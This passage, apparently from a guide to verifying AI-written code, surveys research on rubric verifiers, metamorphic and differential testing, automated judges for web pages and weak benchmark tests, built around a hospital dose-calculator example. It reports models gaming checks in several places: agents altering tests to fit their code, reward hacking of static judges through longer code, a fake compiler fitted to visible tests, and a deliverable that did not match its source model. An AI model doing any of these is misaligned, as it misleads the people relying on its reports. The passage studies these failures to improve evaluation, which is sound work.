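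Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, avoided training a verifier. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository, which is the project's stored code, and wrote a list of criteria specific to that project. It could search files, trace which code calls the faulty function and look up the project's conventions. The criteria fell under four headings: whether the change is small and in the right place, whether it meets the request, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening a test, and whether it should behave properly when it runs. Each criterion i had a weight wᵢ from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). GPT-5 then read each proposed change and set sᵢ to 1 if the change met the criterion and 0 if not, for a total score of

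S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The researchers generated 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem with each of two older open models and compared ways of picking one.

| Basis for picking one of 16 attempts | Qwen3-32B: problems solved (%) | Qwen3-Coder-30B: problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| A model's direct verdict on each change | 37.1 | 50.2 |
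| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| The benchmark's own tests (upper limit) | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Reading the code worked better than running tests here, but the tests were written by a model that had to get them working in an unfamiliar project within 30 turns. Careful tests by someone who knows the project would probably have done better. The rubric scores reached an AUC of 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's attempts. That figure isn't directly comparable with SWE-RM's, because the attempts came from different models.

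Some changes passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 classified 54 percent of the criteria these changes failed as useful, often because the change had missed the root cause or an edge case. The rest included criteria that were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the request. A failed criterion is therefore a good reason to look at the code again, but not enough reason on its own to reject it.

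A script can also get a high average score despite a serious failure. Suppose a rubric for the conversion script is worth 30 points, and the script fails only one criterion, a 3-point must-have that says "leaves weights already in kilograms unchanged". It scores 27/30, or 0.90, but would corrupt the records. Any failed must-have should block the script's release until someone has looked into it.

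### When to combine reading with running

In one training run, Shum and colleagues combined test results with the SWE-RM score. The agent earned 1 point if its change passed the tests, 0 if it failed and −0.5 if the attempt was unfinished, plus the SWE-RM score in every case. The resulting model solved 54.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent for one trained on test results alone. A model trained on the SWE-RM score alone improved faster at first but did worse later.

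Tests give a nearly correct attempt the same zero as a hopeless one, but a verifier that reads each attempt can score them differently. The test results limit the damage when the verifier is wrong. Combining the two works only with a good verifier. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the combination scored 32.5 percent and tests alone scored 30.0 percent, while training on the scores of a badly calibrated verifier gave 15.0 percent.

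The combination is therefore most useful when some tests exist but are thin or unreliable. For the conversion script, the rehearsal on a copy can show which weights change. A human or model reader can then concentrate on what the copy leaves out, such as a nurse's entry during the run or a lost connection after half the records. The researchers in both studies could measure their verifiers only because the code could run. It is unknown how well such verifiers judge code for a plant controller, so their approval should count for less there.

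### Programs that run and return a wrong answer

The analysis of hospital stays is an example of the oracle problem, in which testers can run the program on any input but have no practical way to decide whether the output is correct. The problem becomes more prominent as models improve. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), a study of model-written solvers for quantum computing, found that weaker models mostly produced code that failed to run or misused software libraries, while stronger models mainly had difficulty getting the science right. Most of the benefit of running the code and trying again came within the first five rounds.

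*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often a program runs properly but gives a wrong figure. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. It answered each question three times under each of four conditions, and Necula compared the results with answers prepared in advance.

| What the model had | Exactly right (%) | Wrong among programs that ran (%) |
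|---|---|---|
| The question and the name of the dataset | 27.8 | 64.8 |
| The same, plus a description of the dataset | 51.1 | 33.3 |
| The same, plus up to three attempts with error messages | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| The same, plus up to three attempts without error messages | 76.7 | 20.7 |

The description, which explained the dataset's codes and units, cut the number of programs that selected the wrong data from 39 to 4 out of 90. Error messages had no measurable benefit beyond that of the extra attempts, although the margin of error, about 12 points either way, means a modest effect is possible. Running the code still helped because it identified programs that needed another attempt, but it could not identify those that returned a well-formed answer in the wrong unit. Even under the best condition, one in five answers from programs that ran was wrong.

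Some apparent errors came from incomplete instructions. In an earlier run, Necula's instructions did not specify how to label rankings or units, although the scoring depended on both, and this lowered the score in the condition with error messages by 23.4 points. A team comparing an agent's figures with known ones should first check that it asked the agent for the same thing.

Silent errors are also common in less structured work. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent had scored zero, and 405 of them had returned normal-looking but incorrect output. In one example, an operation produced a tidy 25-row table whose rows did not correspond properly. It proposes checking individual operations while the program runs, so that a bad step stops the analysis. The hospital's program, for instance, could check that every admission matches exactly one child before it averages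 anything.

Agents do test their own scientific code, often badly. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could run and revise their programs. The researchers then examined all 249 completed submissions that were wrong and had a panel of models classify the weaknesses in the agents' own checks. A submission could have several:

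- In 73.1 percent, the agent had tested too few conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried one program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape.
- In 70.3 percent, the agent had relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have.
- In 28.5 percent, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results.
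- In 12.0 percent, the agent had changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the program.

The three judging models fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model settled the rest, so the shares are approximate. The shares also describe only failures, and the six models often got these tasks right. In a separate test, 15 models wrote programs for the same tasks without running anything, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1 percent of attempts.

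### Relations between outputs

A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know how two outputs should be related, which is called a metamorphic relation. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a defined way, runs the program again and checks the two outputs against the relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to 1998 and reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used it. The method's main attraction is that testers can use one relation to check the program on any number of automatically generated inputs.

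The dose function has known outputs, so it is a good place to see what relations can and can't catch. Suppose the team has added a unit field. Two relations follow from the rule:

1. Doubling the weight doubles the dose, until the cap.
2. Changing the unit of weight, with the weight itself unchanged, does not change the dose.

The first is slightly wrong as it stands. The ward rounds down to a multiple of 10 mg, so 13.7 kg gives 200 mg and 27.4 kg gives 410 mg, which is not quite double. A tester who insists on exact doubling will get false alarms from correct code. If f(w) is the dose in milligrams for a weight of w kilograms, the correct relation for weights up to 33.3 kg is

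f(2w) = 2f(w) or f(2w) = 2f(w) + 10.

The second relation needs a similar allowance of 10 mg, because rounding a weight in pounds can move the dose across a rounding step.

| Fault in the program | Doubling the weight | Changing the unit | One worked case: 20 kg gives 300 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the unit field | Misses it | Catches it: 44.1 lb gives 660 mg, but 20 kg gives 300 mg | Misses it |
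| Returns 400 mg at exactly 30 kg, as in the old leaflet | Catches it: 15 kg gives 220 mg, so 30 kg must give 440 or 450 mg | Catches it if the tester tries 30 kg | Misses it |
| Multiplies by 12 instead of 15 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it: the program gives 240 mg |

The relations miss the wrong multiplier because 12 mg per kg is just as proportional to weight as 15 mg per kg. A program that always returned zero would also pass. One worked case catches both faults, so it makes sense to use relations and worked cases together.

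The rounding problem is typical. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that testers usually guess relations or extract them from examples, so the relations themselves may be wrong. Optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan, are an exception because their relations can be proved mathematically. Even proven relations can't detect every kind of error. Language models can also suggest relations. In work surveyed by *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), the model derives them from the specification alone before it is given the program, which makes it less likely to copy the program's mistakes.

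Hamdi and colleagues describe a case in which testing a relation between inputs and outputs revealed an error that comparison with a known answer had missed. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for the deformation of a rubber-like material, and it matched an exact solution to within about a hundred-billionth. GPT-6 Astra, working as a separate tester, shifted every point on the object's edge by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with them, but one didn't, and Fable traced the fault to an incorrect derivative. In another task, GLM-5.2's program passed a similar check but was still wrong on a distorted shape.

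The tester in that experiment had the specification and a compiled copy of the program but not its source code. When the roles were reversed, with Astra writing and Fable testing, the estimated chance that three attempts would all be correct was 88.8 percent. When each model wrote programs alone without running them, the chance was 68.8 percent for Astra and 79.4 percent for Fable. The pair could also run and revise its code, so the separate tester accounts for only part of the gain.

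Relations like these can also help check the analysis of hospital stays. Reordering the records should not change the answer, expressing stays in hours instead of days should multiply it by 24, and swapping the two groups of children should reverse its sign. None of these checks would reveal that the faulty scale was in the ward for the sickest children, who would have stayed longer anyway.

### Known answers and invented data

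A tester can often work out the answer to a small version of the problem. For example, an average difference can be calculated by hand for ten invented admissions, and many engineering problems have exact solutions for simple shapes. The cases should vary, since a program can be right for a cube but wrong for other shapes. The tester also has to decide how much error to allow. In one example from Hamdi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement being measured, so a result of zero would have passed.

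For a statistical analysis, the tester can invent data in which the true answer is known. A short script creates records for 10,000 imaginary children and adds half a day to the stays of those with a wrong weight. The program should return about 0.5, or about zero if the script adds nothing. The tester repeats this with many random datasets and also checks the program's margins of error. Its 95 percent intervals should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time.

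Invented data contains only the complications that the tester puts in, so the tester should include the ones that people on the ward suspect. For example, the tester could make the sickest imaginary children more likely to have a wrong weight. If the program then returns 2 days instead of 0.5, it is counting the effect of illness as an effect of the scale.

A team can also check forecasting code, because the right output eventually becomes known. The team can give the program data up to the end of 2024, have it forecast 2025 and compare the forecast with what happened. The program must not use anything recorded later, including corrections made in 2025 to figures for 2024. Good results for one past year are also weak evidence of how the program will perform in a year with an epidemic.

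### A second implementation

In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two programs that should agree and investigates any difference in their outputs. The tester can compare the programs on millions of inputs without anyone working out the correct outputs. Agreement is strong evidence that the outputs are correct only if the programs rarely make the same mistake on the same input.

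The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without consulting one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

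Let pᵢ be the share of tests that version i failed. If the versions failed independently, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails on a given test would be

P₀ = ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ),

and the probability that two or more fail together would be 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 joint failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, and on two tests eight versions failed at once.

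Six of the 27 individual versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. The remaining faults tended to be in the same difficult places. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. At least two missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and each shared fault they had analysed involved programmers from both universities.

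Programs written by different coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents from several companies, and 48 programs in three languages passed the initial 200 tests. In a million further tests, there were 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language didn't solve the problem, as the programs in each language, taken alone, had 419 joint failures.

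Several versions can still be better than one. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. This cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. More than half of the single programs had no failures, so most of the benefit came from outvoting the few bad ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain on 224 contest problems with twelve models. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. With programs from a single model, the figure was less than 30 percent.

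Repeated runs of one model are a particularly weak check. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when a model misread a problem report, its wrong repairs were nearly identical from run to run. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software on which lives depend, because the required failure rates are too low to measure.

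An error in a shared source can also appear in both implementations. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a simulation from a published paper whose equation lacked a term, and the program lacked it too. Automated checks alone did not find the error, and finding it took human review and extensive testing. A second agent working from the same paper could easily have left out the same term, and the two programs would then have agreed.

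The second implementation should therefore differ in more than its code. For the hospital stays, a statistician could start from the original question and the raw records and use an established statistics package, without looking at the agent's program. If the statistician gets 0.1 days and the agent's program gets 0.4, the statistician should compare the intermediate results, starting with the number of children in each group, until they find the first step where the two analyses differ. Averaging the two results would hide the problem.

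## Judging interfaces and other work where taste decides

One nurse may find the dose calculator's screen clear and another may find it cluttered, even if the code behind it has no errors. They can't trace their disagreement to a particular step, as someone could with two conflicting analyses of hospital stays. The same problem arises with web pages, games and animations.

### What tests can settle

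The Qwen Team point out in *The Verification Horizon* that a web page written by an agent can run without an error and still look poor, animate badly or respond wrongly to a click. A browser will display white text on pale yellow without an error, because both colours are valid. In a game, a character can land exactly where the code specifies and still feel sluggish to control.

Much of a task where taste decides can still be tested. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of generated web pages, gives its human annotators a 16-item list that separates functional items (the page loads, the controls behave as specified, the browser logs no errors) from aesthetic ones such as consistent spacing. According to *JoyFrontBench* (2026), the older WebGen-Bench similarly uses browser tests for behaviour and assesses appearance separately. The same division applies to the dose calculator's screen.

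| Part of the screen | A test can check | People have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight field | It accepts 13.7, rejects letters and works from the keyboard | Whether a nurse in a hurry finds it at once |
| Dose | It shows 200 mg for 13.7 kg, in text with enough contrast | Whether it stands out from everything else |
| Message for a blank weight | It appears, and screen-reading software can read it aloud | Whether the wording helps or annoys |
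| Overall style | It loads the hospital's fonts and colours | Whether it looks trustworthy, dated or copied |

Programs can check only some accessibility rules. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard, set a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text, which a program can calculate. A program can also detect whether an image has a text description, but a person has to judge whether the description is useful.

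Measurement can sometimes settle a question of taste once the purpose is clear. A hospital ward can check whether a dose is displayed in large enough type by having ten nurses read it from arm's length and counting the misreadings. Nobody has a comparable measure for whether a restaurant's page feels welcoming or a game feels original. Benchmark designers often leave such work out, as SWE-Clar did with design jobs that tests could not assess.

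### Comparison by people

A score of seven out of ten means different things to different people, so evaluators often ask which of two pieces of work is better. In *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators compared one model's pages with those of four others on 40 tasks, which made 160 pairs. Each pair appeared side by side in random order, labeled A and B without the models' names. The annotators checked every requirement before considering looks and usability, then chose A, B or a tie.

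Hiding the models' names prevents their reputations from influencing the vote, and randomizing which side each page appears on cancels out any preference for the left. Checking requirements first makes it harder for an attractive page to win with a feature missing. But the annotators worked from screenshots, so they couldn't have penalized a page for a menu that took three seconds to open.

To turn votes into a ranking, researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

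P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. The ranking comes from the ratings that best fit all the votes.

A high place in that ranking doesn't make the work good enough to use. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, had AI agents carry out 240 freelance projects, including games, product designs and architectural drawings. Each project came with a brief, the input files and the finished work of a professional. The professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200. The researchers fixed the professionals' Elo rating at 1,000. The best agent, Manus, got 509 and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 411, so by the Elo formula Manus would win about 64 percent of comparisons with Gemini. Yet evaluators accepted 2.5 percent of Manus's projects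 and 0.8 percent of Gemini's.

Those percentages are automation rates, the index's main measure. A project counts as automated if the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators compare the two deliverables and decide by majority. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed list of criteria for each project, but a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, so they switched to an overall judgment. They also told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would and set aside their own preferences.

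The best automation rate has since risen fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Some of the rise comes from a better setup, which gave each agent more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised its drafts. At this rate, a client who commissions one project will usually get work that falls short, and has to look at the work to find out. The rate is probably higher for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as better at coding, reasoning and vision.

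The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time on whether to accept a project, but this is weak evidence that taste hardly matters, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Many of the failures in 2025 also had nothing to do with taste, since 35.7 percent of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6 percent had corrupted files. When evaluators judged which of two agents had done better, with ties allowed, agreement fell to 56.9 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall too as the work becomes more complex.

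### Judges that read code and screenshots

Experts can't review every attempt during training, so they are usually replaced by a rubric judge, a model that grades work against a list of criteria. Agentic Rubrics took a similar approach to code repairs. The Qwen Team's version grades a web page using its code and screenshots. The team tried it on 671 web tasks with checklists that averaged 25.9 items. Functional items made up 37.7 percent of the checklist items and content 19 percent, while visual quality, layout and ease of use together made up about 35 percent.

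Splitting the judgment into parts helps. On 200 pairs of pages for which people had a clear preference, *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) found 43.3 percent higher agreement with the human votes when a judge scored several dimensions than when it gave one overall mark. In *WebVR* (2026), a rubric raised agreement from 64.0 to 86.7 percent for judges that saw both code and video. The task there was to recreate an existing page from a recording, which leaves less room for taste than designing a new one.

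The Qwen Team used their judges to rank eight models and compared the result with a ranking from human annotators. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.81 with Qwen3.7-Plus as the scoring model and 0.905 with Qwen3.6-Max. Kendall's τ for Qwen3.6-Max was 0.786, which corresponds to 25 of the 28 possible pairs of models being in the same order as in the human ranking and three being reversed.

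The models did far worse when judging which of two pages for the same task was better. Over 15,698 such comparisons, Qwen3.6-Max agreed with people 34 to 36 percent of the time and Qwen3.7-Plus 40 to 41 percent. Qwen3.6-Max was therefore less reliable on single comparisons, even though it did better at ranking.

A coin toss would get 50 percent if every comparison had a winner, so ties probably explain part of the low figures. If people call two pages equal and the judge scores them 81 and 79, that may count as a disagreement. Other judges have done much better. *WebCraftBench* (2026) reports automated scores that matched human votes on 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3 percent, and most of the misses were pairs with nearly equal scores. Six annotators had first reviewed and corrected the votes, which removed careless ones and probably raised the figure. A large difference in score is therefore some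 evidence of which page people would prefer, but a small difference is very little evidence.

### From ranking models to accepting one page

An automated judge can rank models well and still be unreliable on a single page. Suppose models A and B each build 600 pages, and people prefer A's page in 480 of the 600 comparisons. The judge agrees with people only 60 percent of the time, whichever model built the page they prefer. It correctly chooses A in 288 of the 480 cases (60 percent) and mistakenly chooses A in 48 of the other 120 (40 percent). The judge therefore ranks A first by 336 to 264, as people do, although 240 of its 600 verdicts are wrong.

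In general, if people prefer A in a share p of cases and the judge is right in a share q, then A's expected share of the judge's votes is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

When p and q are both above one half, even if q is only slightly above, A comes out ahead over hundreds of pages because the mistakes cancel out. But a hospital with only one dose screen to approve has no other pages to offset a mistake, and it would get a wrong verdict four times in ten.

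Asking the same judge again may not help, because something about the page may mislead it each time. A score of 82 out of 100 is also not a safe basis for approval, because whether a page clears a pass mark of 80 can depend on the wording of the prompt. When the Qwen Team gave their judges stricter instructions, the scores fell but the models' ranking stayed the same. A team that wants a pass mark has to set it by having the judge score pages that its client has already accepted or rejected.

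For the judge's mistakes to cancel out, they must also be unrelated to which model wrote the page. If the judge favours long code and model B writes long code, judging more pages will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Judges that operate the page

The Qwen Team found that weakness when it used judges' scores as training rewards. Models trained against static judges, which don't operate the page, learned to write longer and longer styling and program code because it raised their scores. This is the same kind of reward hacking as tampering with tests. With a judge that operated the page, code length stayed stable and the trained model scored higher on test tasks.

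Static judges also miss many errors that appear only when a page is used. *FronTalk* (2026) gives the example of a page that should update when the user picks an option from a dropdown menu. A screenshot captures only one state of the page, and a judge reading the code may overlook a small error.

The Qwen Team's interactive judge works in three stages:

1. A planning model receives the criteria and a description of the page, including its buttons and fields, and writes the whole list of clicks, scrolls and entries in one go.
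2. A program carries out the list in a real browser and records the screen and every change.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the criteria.

A person would decide each click after seeing the result of the last. The Qwen Team avoided this because it costs more and because early mistakes lead to later ones. But a plan fixed in advance can't adapt, so if the second click opens an unexpected window, the remaining actions may test nothing.

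According to the Qwen Team, the judge is hard to sway with long code because its score comes from the page's behaviour, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the judge also reads the source. More likely, the recording limits how much impressive-looking code can raise the score, because 500 extra lines of styling won't make a broken button work. The team also had an intermediate model produce four attempts at each task, filtered them with this judge and trained the model on the selected work. The model's score on an internal test with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84.

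Operating the software doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, even on questions of fact. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on whether an agent had completed a task on a computer, phone or website. Judges given written instructions but no special training, from a small open model to GPT-5.4, were right 68 to 70 percent of the time. A small judge trained to choose its checks reached 74 percent. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge looked for one slide without notes and stopped when it found it. A human tester can also start by looking for a single fault that would make the work unacceptable.

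The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened the deliverables in real applications. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about the same share of older models' projects as people had, 3.3 percent, and then used it to judge projects by two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people (%) | Accepted by the automated judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
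| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 18.8 |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a correlation of 0.90. But even if it had accepted every project that people accepted, 65 percent of its acceptances for GPT-5.5 and 56 percent of those for Opus 4.8 would have been false. One GPT-5.5 project shows how this can happen. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude model and a good-looking picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture to notice the mismatch, and the Center for AI Safety found that judges that can't reliably operate the software don't do that.

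### Average taste and one client's taste

It's reasonable to expect judges to improve with more human votes, because people's preferences have a lot in common. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers compare 600 pairs of mobile screens made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When 13 of them explained their choices, they most often mentioned clean, readable layouts and obvious main buttons, which are preferences a model can learn from anybody's votes. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports identical agreement figures and adds that strong preferences matched the majority's choice 77.7 percent of the time and weak ones 66.9 percent. Shared preferences may be most of what matters for a plain form like the dose screen, because designers agreed on 72 percent of comparisons between forms, more than for any other type of screen.

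Across all screens, however, two designers agreed on only 62.4 percent of pairs. Since chance would give 50 percent, that is about a quarter of the way from guessing to full agreement:

(0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248.

When designers split evenly over a pair of interfaces, some wanted a calm screen with few options and others wanted everything in view. Some thought dark colours looked premium, while others trusted light ones. More votes would measure this disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it. A judge trained on the pooled votes can learn that half the designers like dark screens, but that doesn't help a client who hates them.

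Peng and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each designer on 360 of that designer's own choices. These models correctly predicted the designer's other choices 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for a single model trained on 20 times as many choices from all the designers, and 57.7 percent for GPT-5 without any examples. Training on one designer's choices worked better, but 60 percent is still poor accuracy, and each designer had spent about 90 minutes on the comparisons. Some had changed their minds while choosing. Newer models may do better, but for a single screen it's quicker to show the client two versions.

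Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

Learned preferences are most useful early, for discarding pages that almost anyone would reject. The people who will use or pay for the result should choose among the remaining versions.

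### An acceptance procedure

For the dose screen, the team can settle most of this in two short meetings, with the tests in between.

1. **Agree on examples and criteria first.** Before the agent starts, the nurses pick two or three screens they like using and one they dislike, and explain why. "Modern" is no use as a criterion, but "as uncluttered as the infusion pump's screen" is. Separate the essentials, such as the dose being the largest text on the screen, from preferences that the agent may trade against each other.

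2. **Test what can be tested.** Run the form, the links, the keyboard controls and the contrast check in a browser, at the screen sizes the ward uses. Send failures back before anyone judges the appearance. The Qwen Team found that evaluators without a rubric tended to prefer visually impressive pages that didn't work properly.

3. **Compare alternatives blind.** Have the agent make three or four versions and include the screen the ward uses now. Remove names, put the versions in random order, and let nurses enter real weights in each one instead of looking at pictures. Give them the option of rejecting them all. Don't rely on these votes for the quality of the code. People judging web work care more about how a page looks and responds than about how its code is structured, according to *CriterAlign* (2026).

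4. **Name who decides.** The nurses' votes are advice. The senior nurse chooses the layout, and the pharmacist can veto anything that might make a dose easy to misread. If either rejects a version, the reason goes on the list of criteria, so that the agent isn't left guessing in the next round. If the nurses split evenly between a light screen and a dark one, the senior nurse picks one and the team stops voting.

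## Testing model-written code so that a pass means something

The senior nurse can choose between two screens, but the dose for an 80 kg adolescent isn't a matter of taste. The ward's record sets a cap of 1 g per dose, so the function must return 1,000 mg, and a test can check that it does. It is harder to say what the team knows once every test has passed. A pass can mislead in three ways, and all of them could happen with the dose function:

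- The tests are too weak. They cover 10, 20 and 40 kg, and the code has no cap.
- The tests share the author's misreading. The record calls for no dose when the weight is blank. The agent takes this to mean a dose of 0 mg, its test expects 0, and the child's chart now lists a dose that nobody gave.
- The code fits the tests and little else. The agent revised it until the tested weights came out right, and other weights still come out wrong.

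Tests can also be unfair, which means that they reject correct code.

### Weak tests and unfair tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wrong code gets past weak tests. It used the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests come from the pull requests that fixed the problems. Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, not to distinguish every correct repair from every wrong one. The researchers used a model to strengthen the tests in two steps. The model first wrote tests for lines that the repair affected but the original tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong repairs that still passed, and more tests to reject them.

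The stronger tests rejected 19.8 percent (2,184 of 11,041) of the patches (proposed code changes) from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted the published verdicts for all 39 agents and found a rejection rate of 18.6 percent (2,682 of 14,446).

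One task concerned Django, a framework for building websites, which had to pass a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The original test used a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text, so they would fail if the password were a number. The problem report, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so someone could reasonably argue that the new test, which uses one, is too strict.

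Many of the other rejections are open to the same objection. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the official repair, and revised or removed those tests. Some unfair tests remained. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected and concluded that eight were correct. They also found three wrong patches among 30 that had passed both sets of tests, which brought the total number of wrong patches to 55. For 32 of those 55, a model judged that the problem report may not require what the failing test checks.

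That leaves at most 23 of the 60 rejections beyond dispute. If the same share held for every project, about 7 percent of passing patches would be clearly wrong on this evidence, and whether another 11 percent or so were wrong would depend on how one reads the problem report. Sixty patches from one project are a weak basis for that estimate, but the 18.6 percent is better read as an upper limit on the share of passing patches these tests show to be wrong than as a count of broken patches.

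Harder tasks don't come with better tests. Yu and colleagues could strengthen the tests for about as large a share of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks, 286 of which were flagged by an automated filter. After agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4 percent of all public tasks). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Neither review covered the tasks the filter let through, so the true share may be higher.

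OpenAI sorted the faults into four types (the dose examples are added here).

| Fault | How it could appear in the dose function | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details the task doesn't give | The message for a blank weight must read exactly "Enter weight" | Correct code fails |
| The task omits a requirement that hidden tests check | The tests expect rounding down, and the request never mentions rounding | Correct code fails |
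| The task points to the wrong behaviour | The request gives the cap as 1 g per day, and the tests use 1 g per dose | Correct code fails |
| Tests cover too little | No test uses a weight above 66.7 kg | Wrong code passes |

A model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed some of the broken tasks, because even the lower count of broken tasks leaves at most 72.6 percent sound. On the broken ones, it may have passed a weak test, or guessed or remembered a detail that nobody had asked for. A hospital that tests code the same way will have the same trouble interpreting its results, so the team should check a failed test against the ward's record before sending the code back.

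### Code fitted to the tests

Hidden tests are the usual way to check whether code works beyond the visible tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used them on 30 large programs, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests check each feature separately. The hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both. As in Sion and April's study, the result is a gap between visible and hidden pass rates, but *SpecBench* counts individual tests instead of whole programs.

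The agents, from late 2025 and early 2026, passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

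Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, but that term is too strong for most of it because deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme one, a supposed compiler passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the agent's attempts had selected it over a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. More often, parts that worked separately failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

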